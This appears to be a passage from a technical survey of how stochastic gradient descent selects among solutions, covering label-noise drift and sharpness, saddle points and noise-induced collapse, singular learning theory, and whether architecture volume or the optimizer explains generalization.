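gradient fluctuation = s₁/q + (s₁ + s₂)q

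The terms with 1/q come from the hidden weight, whose gradient contains u₁, and the terms with q come from the two output weights. Sharpness is lowest at q = 1/√2, but fluctuation is lowest at q = √(s₁/(s₁ + s₂)).

| Noise variance s₁ | Noise variance s₂ | q with the least fluctuation | Sharpness (trace) there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.83, the lowest possible |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
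| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 10.25 |

In the last row, the noisy output is the one whose correct answer is always zero. The noise that reaches u₂ is multiplied by v, so a small v reduces the fluctuation. But u₁ must then be large to keep u₁v equal to 1, and a large u₁ makes the loss curve steeply along v. The fluctuation is 0.20 at the selected solution, compared with 0.73 at the flattest one, but sharpness is more than three times as high. Sharpness rises to about 100 when s₂ is 10,000 times s₁, and it keeps growing without limit as that ratio increases. In the middle row, the same imbalance in the other direction barely changes sharpness, so the effect also depends on which output is noisy.

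The drift ends at the same point wherever it begins. With the variances in the last row, sharpness rises from 3 to 10.25 in a run that reaches the solutions at q = 1, and falls from about 20 to 10.25 in one that reaches them at q = 0.05. A rise or fall in sharpness during training is poor evidence about what SGD favors, because the change also depends on the initial weights.

Xu and colleagues prove the general version for deep linear networks. All solutions with the least fluctuation have the same Hessian eigenvalues, and they are the flattest solutions only if the label noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong and uncorrelated across the outputs. They conclude that SGD has no inherent bias toward flat solutions in this model. The earlier argument that gradient noise follows the Hessian relied on another form of the isotropy condition, that the size of the errors does not depend on the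 input. Even in a network with one output, the solutions with the least fluctuation can differ from those with the smallest Hessian trace if some inputs have noisier labels than others.

This cause of sharpening differs from the one behind the edge of stability, which also operates in full-batch training. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to gradient descent on a single fixed batch partway through training, its sharpness stopped rising.

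They also tested networks that the theory does not cover. In one test, a network with four hidden neurons learned to imitate one with 100. When trained on labels with noise of standard deviation 3 on one output and 0.03 on the other, it ended at a sharper solution than when both outputs had noise of standard deviation 3. Unequal noise also led to sharper solutions in a classifier for handwritten digits, a recurrent network (which processes its input one element at a time) and a small transformer, with both squared error and cross-entropy. Sharpness generally increased with the noise imbalance and then leveled off. They attribute the leveling off to runs too short to complete the drift.

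These tests support the direction of the effect, but the conditions were extreme. The noise variances often differed by a factor of 10,000, and for the digits, the added noise was as large as the labels or ten times larger. The experimenters made the noise unequal by lowering it on some outputs, which also reduced the total noise. In the linear theory this reduction doesn't affect the final sharpness, because only the ratios between the variances do, but that may not hold for a network too small to imitate its teacher exactly.

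Xu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could sharpen language models, because words like "the" are often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are hard, which makes the noise very unequal. They did not test this on text. Their transformer processed sequences of four random vectors, and their theory describes plain SGD rather than AdamW or Muon.

The theory also assumes a small learning rate and does not predict how long the drift takes. At a larger learning rate, the solution with the least fluctuation may be unstable. In the last row of the table, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about 10.2, so even full-batch gradient descent cannot stay at that solution if the learning rate is above 0.2. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that very large learning rates might suppress the sharpening.

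### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and three colleagues challenged the focus on flatness. As in the two-weight network, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can leave every output unchanged while making the trace or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large. Sharpness by these measures therefore can't by itself explain why one function works better on new data than another.

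The objection does not refute the results about drift, because SGD takes its steps in the actual weights, and rescaling those weights changes the gradients and the noise. Label-noise SGD does move along the curve aw = 1 toward equal weights, where the trace is lowest. But this movement does not change the network's predictions, because the network computes the same function at every point on the curve.

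The same is true of the three-weight example, and of deep linear networks in general as long as the training inputs vary in every direction. The network multiplies its input by the same matrix no matter how sharp the solution that the noise selects. In the experiment with curves through 12 points, however, the solutions differed between the training points, so the drift changed the network's outputs. Which minimum the noise selects affects a model's behavior only if the minima compute different functions.

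One reply to the objection is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling can't change. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) build on earlier invariant measures and define sharpness as trace(G⁻¹H). Here G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in the weights. Recording a weight in units ten times as large multiplies both its curvature and its entry in G by 100, so their ratio stays the same. They argue that SGD is more likely to end at minima where this invariant sharpness is low.

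The argument depends on strong assumptions. G must be positive definite around every minimum, which means that any change in the weights changes the predictions. But moving along aw = 1 changes no prediction, so G is zero in that direction and has no inverse. Ahmed and colleagues also assume that loss barriers separate the minima and that the loss is zero at each of them. Together, these assumptions exclude the connected sets of minima that cause the rescaling problem.

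Even for isolated minima, the proof does not establish a preference for low invariant sharpness. Its probability for a valley depends only on the Hessian, as it would if the noise were uniform. G appears in the formula because Ahmed and colleagues multiply and divide by its determinant, which they acknowledge is an algebraic identity and not a derivation. They also assume that the noise covariance is proportional to G, but the thermal distribution they use satisfies their equation only if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

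Their experiments can't settle the matter either. The full matrix G is too large to compute, so they estimate only its diagonal. They note that rescaling changes this estimate, though less than it changes the ordinary trace. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the estimated invariant sharpness from 388 to 71,656 and the ordinary trace from 0.8 to 143.7. The ratio between the two measures stayed near 500 throughout, so the new measure provided almost no extra information in these runs. They had predicted that invariant sharpness would increase in proportion to batch size, or 16-fold, but it increased about 185-fold on the digits and sixfold on CIFAR-10.

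An invariant measure could still help compare the functions that different networks compute, including in research on whether flat minima generalize better. It is less suited to predicting where SGD ends up, because it has the same value for all weights that compute the same function, and SGD's drift depends on the differences between those weights.

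## Saddle points and directions in which the noise vanishes

SGD needs noise to move along the floor of a valley. It also needs noise to leave a saddle point, because the full gradient is zero there even though lower loss lies nearby. In some networks the noise vanishes at these points, so SGD can end at a saddle point, or even a maximum, that full-batch gradient descent would leave.

### How noise helps SGD leave a saddle

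The loss ½(x² − y²), where x and y are the weights, has a saddle point at x = y = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1. A run that starts at y = 0.000001 takes about 145 steps to reach y = 1, and in a run that starts at exactly y = 0, y stays at 0. If the gradient also contains noise of about 0.01 in the y direction, the first step moves y by about 0.001, and y reaches 1 after about 70 more steps.

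A random start almost never lands exactly on y = 0, so gradient descent eventually leaves such saddles even without noise. But Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) prove in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that saddles can delay gradient descent for exponentially many steps, even from ordinary random starts. With random perturbations, it needs only polynomially many steps.

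Ge, Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for SGD in *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015). They assume that every critical point other than a minimum has a direction of negative curvature, which they call the strict saddle property. Where the gradient is large, each step lowers the expected loss. Near a saddle, noise moves the weights slightly in a downhill direction and the gradient then amplifies this movement, so the expected loss falls within about 1/η steps. Near a minimum, the run stays close to it. SGD therefore comes close to some minimum after a number of steps proportional to 1/η², up to logarithmic factors.

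The proof requires a small learning rate and a fixed upper limit on the size of the gradient noise. It also requires noise in every direction, which Ge and colleagues guarantee by adding a random vector of length 1 to each minibatch gradient. This addition is unnecessary if the minibatch noise already has substantial variance in every direction.

In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017), Jin, Ge and colleagues greatly reduced the bound on the number of steps needed to escape a saddle. They use the full gradient and add a random displacement only when the gradient is small. The points from which gradient descent gets stuck form a thin band around the saddle, so a random displacement is very unlikely to land in it. With D weights, their bound grows as log⁴D, compared with at least D⁴ for the 2015 result. Going from a million to a billion weights multiplies log⁴D by about 5 and D⁴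 by a trillion. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the analysis to minibatch gradients, but still adds artificial noise.

Developers rarely add such noise, so in practice escaping a saddle depends on whether minibatch noise points in the right directions. *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (2018) reports that in networks with up to 32 hidden layers, minibatch gradients kept a substantial component along the direction of most negative curvature, regardless of the network's width and depth. But the experimenters measured this at random settings of the weights, so it is weak evidence about the noise at a saddle.

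### When the noise vanishes at the critical point

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and the loss on each example is ½hθ², where h is −6 for half the examples and 5 for the other half. The average curvature is −0.5, so θ = 0 is a maximum. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent multiplies θ by 1.05 at each step and moves away from zero. SGD with a batch size of one multiplies θ by 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability.

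The average of these factors is also 1.05, but a typical run has about as many increases as decreases. One increase and one decrease together multiply θ by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, or about 0.89 per step. After 100 steps, full-batch gradient descent has multiplied θ by 131, while the median SGD run has multiplied it by 0.000014. θ is then farther from zero than when it started in about 3% of SGD runs, and after 1,000 steps in fewer than one in a billion.

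The average over all SGD runs is still 131 times the starting value. It comes mostly from runs with around 76 increases in 100 steps, and only about one run in 11 million has that many. Meterez and colleagues' example with step factors of 0 and −2 had the same gap between average and typical behavior, but its critical point was a minimum.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the exact condition for collapse in one dimension. The weight converges to the critical point, with probability approaching 1, if and only if

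average of log|1 − ηh| < 0

For small learning rates, this is approximately

η > −2 × (average of h) / (average of h²)

The formula gives a threshold of 0.033 in the example. Larger batches make h vary less from step to step, so they can allow SGD to escape at the same learning rate:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Average factor | Typical factor | What θ does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.004 | Leaves the maximum |
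| 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.89 | Collapses to zero |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.97 | Collapses to zero |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.05 | 1.01 | Leaves the maximum |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.18 in size | Diverges, because the steps are too large |

The example breaks two assumptions that Ge and colleagues make, so it doesn't contradict their result. The noise is proportional to θ, so it grows without limit as θ moves away from zero, and a single step can halve the distance to zero however large that distance is. The noise also shrinks to zero as θ does, so nothing pushes the weight out again.

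Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested cases of this kind in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. In one, the loss had a maximum at zero and minima at ±0.71. At a learning rate of 0.8, the runs concentrated at the maximum and none converged to a minimum, although many had started close to one.

They also trained a network with one hidden neuron on a single input with two contradictory labels, −1 and 2. The best possible loss is 2.25, and the loss is 2.5 at a saddle where both weights are zero. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the best loss. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle. Training diverged only at about 0.11, so one could not tell from the loss that 0.1 was too high.

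The attraction can outweigh SGD's tendency to reach flat minima. In another of their landscapes, the noise is proportional to one weight, w₁. Two minima lie where w₁ is zero, and two flatter ones lie where it is not. They prove that with enough noise, if SGD converges at all, it converges to the sharper pair. This result requires noise that they chose separately from the curvature, unlike the Hessian-shaped noise that drives SGD out of sharp valleys.

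Adam might behave differently, because dividing by the recent gradient size partly offsets the shrinking steps. In a one-weight test, Adam without momentum still converged to a maximum. With momentum, it stayed away from the maximum but didn't reach the minimum either. AMSGrad, a variant whose divisor never shrinks, converged to the maximum both with and without momentum.

### Dead and duplicate neurons

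Vanishing noise is common in neural networks because of their symmetries. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every training example gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical. A neuron whose bias and incoming and outgoing weights are all zero also stays that way, provided its activation function gives zero for an input of zero. Its output is zero, so the gradient of its outgoing weights is zero, and because those weights are zero, the gradients of its bias and incoming weights are zero too.

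In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call such a set of weights an invariant set. Once SGD enters one, it stays there, whatever the minibatches, learning rate or batch size. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons has 1,024 invariant sets in which a neuron is dead and 261,632 in which two neurons are duplicates. When the weights are in one of these sets, a smaller network could compute the same function.

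Random initial weights never lie exactly in such a set, and *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) notes that gradient descent cannot reach one in finite time if the neurons start out different. SGD can nonetheless be drawn ever closer. Chen and colleagues derive a condition for this from the continuous-time equation. In one dimension, if h is the average curvature at the invariant set and Γ is the variance of the curvature between examples, the set attracts SGD when

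h + ηΓ/(2B) > 0

In the earlier example, h is −0.5 and Γ is 30.25. With η = 0.1, the second term is 1.5 for a batch size of one and 0.38 for a batch size of four, matching the table.

Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition when there are many weights. If the noise is equally strong in every direction leading away from the set, having more such directions makes trapping harder, because a sideways step always increases the distance from the set. According to *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), such noise can trap SGD by itself only if there are very few of these directions. Otherwise the loss or weight decay must also pull the weights toward the set. Real gradient noise is far from equal in all directions, so this limit does not rule out collapse in large networks.

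Chen and colleagues also show how collapse could improve a network's answers on new data. They studied a two-layer linear network that learns from noisy examples and can learn each pattern in the data independently. A pattern collapses to zero if its strength is less than ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the size of the gradient noise. The network therefore doesn't learn weak patterns, which are more likely to be accidents of the training data. When the learning rate drops, some of them become learnable again, but those closest to zero take the longest to grow back.

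### Collapse in trained networks

Chen and colleagues looked for duplicate neurons in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. They counted two neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was at most 10% of the size of those weights. Several layers had large groups of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons.

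Another test used a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 at different times. Training loss and test accuracy had leveled off after 10,000 steps, but continuing at the high rate for longer still reduced the number of distinct neurons and led to higher test accuracy once the rate was lowered. This fits the linear model, though it doesn't establish that the collapse caused the improvement.

The effect of batch size fits the theory less well. Halving the batch size should have the same effect as doubling the learning rate, but changing the batch size shifted the number of distinct neurons in complicated ways.

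Duplicate neurons can also arise without noise. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes small networks that converged to solutions in which at least two neurons had the same incoming weights. These solutions lie on a line of critical points, some of which are local minima, so gradient descent can settle there without noise. Chen and colleagues found that the outgoing weights matched too, which is closer to what their theory predicts than a match in the incoming weights alone.

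Collapse is not necessarily permanent, either. Ziyin and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of saddle in a small network with ReLU neurons, which turn negative inputs into zero. Runs began to leave at once when noise remained at the saddle, but only after a marked delay when the saddle came from duplicate neurons and the noise vanished there. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proposes that training generally moves from one such symmetric saddle to another. If so, where a run stops could depend on how long it lasts.

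### Neurons that pretraining has made almost identical

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, found a related trap that can hinder a network when it moves to a new task. Their network has two ReLU neurons and takes points in a plane as input. The first task depends on only one direction, so training with weight decay turns both neurons toward it. The second task is to output each point's distance from the center, for which the neurons should point in opposite directions.

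A ReLU neuron is active on half the plane. If the angle between the two neurons is δ, a fraction δ/π of inputs activates exactly one of them. Only these rare inputs push the neurons apart. On all other inputs, both neurons receive the same linear update, which on average brings them closer together.

Until SGD draws one of the rare inputs, weight decay keeps shrinking the angle and makes such inputs rarer still. If γ is the strength of the weight decay, the expected number of them in all future batches is about

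Bδ / (πγη)

For example, with a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.05 and an angle of one millionth of a radian, this number is 0.1, so most runs would never include an input that could separate the neurons.

In one simulation with these settings, the first task lasted 400 units of time, or 400,000 steps. Gradient descent on the loss averaged over all possible inputs then took about 34 units to separate the neurons. None of four SGD runs from the same starting point separated them. The theorem shows that, with high probability, this failure lasts for a time exponential in 1/η. The batch size needed to avoid it grows exponentially with the length of the first task.

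Lowering the learning rate helps if the length of the first task stays fixed, because SGD then draws more examples before the angle shrinks. The result covers only plain SGD with two neurons and two-dimensional inputs. A language model's neurons respond to thousands of input directions and can differ in many more ways, so the calculation does not apply directly to fine-tuning.

### Singular learning theory

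Some minima are degenerate in a way that the Hessian cannot describe. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at w = 0, but the second is flatter. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this through volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1)

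The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that adds a weaker, logarithmic correction. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the earlier formula for Bayesian evidence, which was the strength of a penalty on large weights.) For the loss w², the region has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the region shrinks 100-fold for w² but only tenfold for w⁴. A lower λ therefore means a more degenerate minimum.

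The coefficient determines how the Bayesian posterior divides its probability between minima when there are many training examples:

−log(evidence) ≈ N × L + λ × log N

Here L is the loss at the minimum and N is the number of examples. If two minima have the same loss but coefficients λ of 1/2 and 1/4, the odds in favor of the more degenerate one, with λ = 1/4, grow as N^(1/4). Increasing N from 10,000 to 100 million multiplies the odds by 10, so with enough data the posterior concentrates almost entirely at the minimum with the lowest λ.

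### Toy landscapes where SGD sticks

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, tested whether SGD shares this preference. Their models have the form Q(w) × x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights. The inputs and labels are independent random numbers, so the best prediction is zero and the loss, apart from constants, is Q². They ran SGD many times on each landscape:

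| Loss | λ at the minima | Where SGD ended |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)² (w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | Almost always at w₀, if the learning rate was high enough |
| (w + w₀)⁴ (w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | In the valley where it started |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Moved along the line toward the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/4 at the origin | Spread out along the line |

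In the table, λ is the exponent of the volume. Corlouer and Macé use a simplified formula that gives twice this value for one weight.

SGD agrees with the Bayesian preference in the first landscape, but probably for another reason. With w₀ = 1.8, the curvature at −w₀ is about 336. The stability limit 2/η is 200 at the learning rate used, 0.01, so even full-batch gradient descent could not stay there. The curvature reaches 200 at w₀ = 1.58, and the paper reports that SGD escaped only when w₀ was above about 1.6. Instability would also explain why batch size had little effect. The paper instead attributes the escapes to rare batches that throw the weight far from the minimum.

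In the second landscape, no run crossed from the less degenerate minimum to the more degenerate one. A barrier separates them, and the noise vanishes at both. More runs ended at w₀, but only because its valley is wider and more runs started in it. This is the clearest case in which SGD differs from the posterior.

The two landscapes with a line of minima have no barrier along the line, so the noise alone causes the difference there. The minibatch gradient is a random number, which depends on the batch, times the gradient of Q. In the third landscape, Q is (w₁² + w₂²)w₁. On the line w₁ = 0, its gradient has size w₂² and is perpendicular to the line, so minibatch noise keeps pushing the weights off the line. The loss pushes them back at an angle, slightly closer to the origin. The weights zigzag toward the origin, slowing as they approach it because the noise is weaker there. Label-noise SGD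 drifts along valley floors similarly.

In the fourth landscape, Q is (w₁² + w₂²)w₁², whose gradient is zero everywhere on the line. Both the full gradient and the noise vanish there, so the runs stop wherever they reach the line. In theory, a run slightly off the line might move slowly toward the origin, but none did within 5,000 steps.

Corlouer and Macé present this as SGD stopping at minima less degenerate than the origin. But the volume exponent λ is 1/4 both on the line and at the origin, and the two differ only in the logarithmic correction. The posterior's bias toward the origin therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. SGD still differs from the posterior, but this landscape is a weak test of whether SGD favors a lower λ.

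For models of this type, Corlouer and Macé prove that the noise covariance at a critical point is proportional to the Hessian. The noise is therefore zero along every degenerate direction, and SGD can move along such a direction only through noise in a curved direction. The proof assumes that the output is linear in the input, which is not true of most networks.

### Singular learning theory and real networks

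In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) offer a theory that could account for both outcomes. They model SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. They find that if SGD settles into a steady local distribution, that distribution is effectively the Bayesian posterior at a different temperature, corrected for how accessible each region is. In this theory, a sticky line would be a region that is hard to leave.

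Researchers have also measured λ in trained networks. Corlouer and Macé cite work on a two-layer transformer in which plateaus in λ marked the boundaries between stages of learning, and work on a smaller model in which λ helped explain changes in how the model arranged its features. These results suggest that λ tracks changes in what a network has learned. They do not show how often SGD ends at each of several solutions with the same loss. Measuring that would require many runs and an estimate of λ for each solution.

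Such a test would be even harder for a large language model. Developers usually stop training these models before they converge, and Corlouer and Macé note that their critical points tend to be saddles. The Bayesian formula compares minima, so it does not directly predict where an unfinished run will stop.

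## How much the architecture decides before the optimizer acts

Noise, stability limits and drift all make SGD more likely to reach some solutions than others. According to a rival explanation of why trained networks work well on new data, these effects are minor. Simple functions fill far more of weight space than complicated ones, the explanation goes, so almost any search for low-loss weights will find a simple function. If so, the network's architecture largely determines the outcome before training starts.

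### Why simple functions fill more of weight space

One way to measure an architecture's bias toward certain functions is to draw weights at random, without training, and count how often each function appears. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never repeat a function.

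Some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one came up about once in 89 draws. If this pattern continues down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are enough to confirm it over only the top ten or so of those orders. The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten each one's list of 128 answers.

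Valle Pérez and colleagues connect this to a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

probability of f ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

Here K approximates the length in bits of the shortest description of the function f, while a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the upper bound about a thousandfold. The bound does not prove that simple functions are common, or even that the architecture favors some functions over others; the evidence for that comes from the counts.

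A simple function can have a large volume because it leaves most of the weights free. Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons but the function needs only 10 of them. The weights leading into those 10 neurons must stay close to particular values, which restricts 10,000 of the layer's 1,000,000 weights. The other 990,000 can take almost any value because the neurons they feed don't affect the output. A function that needs 100 neurons per layer restricts 100,000 weights. If each restricted weight has a one-in-ten chance of landing in its range, the simpler function is more likely by a factor of 10^90,000 per layer.

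Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this idea into a theorem about networks drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can produce the correct answers. A random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples is then wrong on new inputs with a probability of at most about

w × d × W × D / n

apart from constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. The theorem needs no optimizer at all, and a version of it allows some of the training labels to be wrong.

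However, the bound grows with the width W, so it guarantees nothing for a very wide network trained on a fixed amount of data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that random sampling can fail in this case. In matrix factorization, a standard simplified model of deep networks, solutions that generalize well do not make up most of the solution volume when the width is large compared with the depth, and gradient descent is then necessary for good results.

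A preference for simple functions also helps only if the correct answers follow a simple pattern. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on complex functions, it generalized poorly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Mingard, Rees and colleagues extended this work in *Nature Communications* (2025) and found that a function's probability in random networks can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity. When they changed the random weights to make the networks behave more chaotically, the preference for simplicity weakened and generalization got worse.

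### Three versions of the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that training finds each low-loss solution with probability roughly proportional to its share of weight space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes several versions of this hypothesis.

The strongest version of this claim is that SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior, so among weights with equal loss, only the initial distribution affects which ones it reaches. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed something close to this when they used random networks to predict test error. Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false for real networks. By Mandt and colleagues' calculation, SGD's spread around a minimum usually has a different shape from the posterior's, which is one reason to doubt the claim.

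A weaker version of the claim is that SGD ends in each low-loss basin in proportion to the basin's share of the initial distribution, even if it does not follow that distribution within a basin. This can fail too. In the earlier landscape with two valleys, the wide valley contains five-sixths of the low-loss weights, but gradient descent with small steps reaches it only two-thirds of the time.

In a third version, SGD can be unfair between regions, but differences in volume still affect the outcome more than the unfairness does. For two low-loss regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds that training ends in A rather than B as

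log(odds) = log(volume of A / volume of B) + log(density in A / density in B)

The density is the factor by which training has raised the probability of an average point in the region. The third version is that, for suitable choices of A and B, the volume term is larger than the density term even at the end of training. In the landscape with two valleys, the volume ratio is 5 and the density ratio is 0.4, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the larger valley. Training raises the probability of an average point more in the smaller valley, but the difference in volume outweighs this.

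None of these versions implies that trained networks do well on new data. That conclusion also requires well-generalizing solutions to fill most of the low-loss volume, a separate claim about the loss landscape that Pakman and colleagues call the "volume hypothesis". Researchers can test this claim by drawing weights at random, but they need repeated training runs to measure how often SGD reaches each solution.

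### Comparing SGD with the posterior

Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD finds each function with that function's posterior probability. To measure the first, they trained many networks and counted how often each set of answers on a test set appeared. They estimated the second with a Gaussian process. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights, on any fixed set of inputs, follow a joint Gaussian distribution. This distribution can be updated on the training data directly, without sampling random weights until some fit.

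The main experiment trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. There are about 10^30 ways to label the test images, and a network of this size could produce any of them while fitting the training data. The same few tens of labelings made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. For the common labelings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

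The agreement became much weaker when the experimenters replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones:

| Training labels | Test error, SGD | Test error, posterior | Share of SGD's probability on labelings that both methods found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 test images | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% |
| 20% random, 50 test images | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.3% |

Mingard and colleagues explain the difference with basins of attraction, the sets of starting weights from which training reaches a given function. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, it very likely has the larger basin of attraction too, whatever else affects SGD. Random labels make the volumes closer in size, so other influences can change the outcome. For the same reason, the two sets of probabilities agreed more closely with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

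The agreement on correct labels is less detailed than the number of matching functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labeling is roughly the product of the probabilities of its individual errors. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore agree on the probabilities of hundreds of labelings. The posterior is also an approximation that assumes infinitely wide networks, and networks trained on cross-entropy required a further approximation.

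Batch size had a smaller effect. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and made the most common functions about as likely as they were at 128, as expected if the noise scale η/B matters. But with squared-error loss, larger batches gave better results, so more noise did not always help.

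Adam and Adagrad, an older method that also rescales each weight's steps, gave very similar distributions over functions. Two other methods of this kind, RMSprop and Adadelta, resembled each other but differed noticeably from Adam and Adagrad. Scherlis and Belrose suggest, but did not test, that optimizers that rescale steps may partly cancel the volume advantage of simple functions because they move faster in directions where the loss changes little.

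Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture explains why large networks generalize at all, while the optimizer's settings explain smaller differences in accuracy. Their evidence comes from two-class tasks with at most 100 test examples. The data included images, film reviews and radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. Larger test sets quickly become impractical because doubling their size roughly squares the number of networks needed.

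### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested training methods that use no gradients. Their "guess and check" method repeatedly draws every weight at random until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. With very few training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD. So were networks trained by pattern search, which tries out changes to the weights.

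The method works only on tiny problems. Random guessing labels all 16 images in a two-class problem correctly on average once in every 65,536 attempts, and all 32 images once in about 4 billion. A network's labels are not independent guesses, but the number of attempts needed still rises exponentially with the number of examples.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the initial weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew each initial weight from between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. The network's outputs are then so large that the loss almost vanishes as soon as every training example is classified correctly, and SGD nearly stops. Guess and check does not have this problem, because multiplying a whole layer's weights by a positive constant does not change which class the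 network predicts.

With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8% when the weights started between −1 and 1. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3% while guess and check stayed about the same, so guess and check made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. Their final accuracy matched that of networks SGD trained from an ordinary start. SGD therefore ends in a part of the zero-error region that random sampling rarely reaches.

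They then varied the width and depth of the networks to separate the effects of SGD from those of the architecture. If a change helps SGD but not guess and check, the benefit comes from SGD, but if it affects both alike, the cause is the architecture.

- Wider networks were more accurate when trained with SGD, but random sampling gave nearly the same accuracy at every width. The chance that a random network fitted the training data did not change with width either. SGD found networks whose decision boundary lay farther from the examples.
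- Deeper networks were less accurate under random sampling, and SGD either got worse too or stayed level. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the data.

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and two classes, and they do not claim that depth is harmful with more data. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found the opposite effect of depth on another toy problem, in which a small network learns a spiral pattern. The most common networks with zero training error had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

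### How the result depends on the amount of data

With 16 training images, SGD is far better than random sampling, but with 10,000, Mingard and colleagues found it slightly worse than the posterior. Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data could explain such differences. They used 30 to 600 images from ten classes and networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, all restricted to +1 or −1.

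Guess and check won't work at this size, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a counting method from physics. It flips a few weights at a time and records the network's training and test accuracy. Each time it visits a combination of accuracies, it lowers the chance of returning to that combination, until it visits all of them about equally often. Common combinations need the largest total reduction, so the size of the reduction estimates how many networks have each combination. The largest run took 645 hours.

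For their basic network, the test accuracies were as follows. "Random" means the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training image.

| Data | Training images | Random | Full-batch training | Minibatch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
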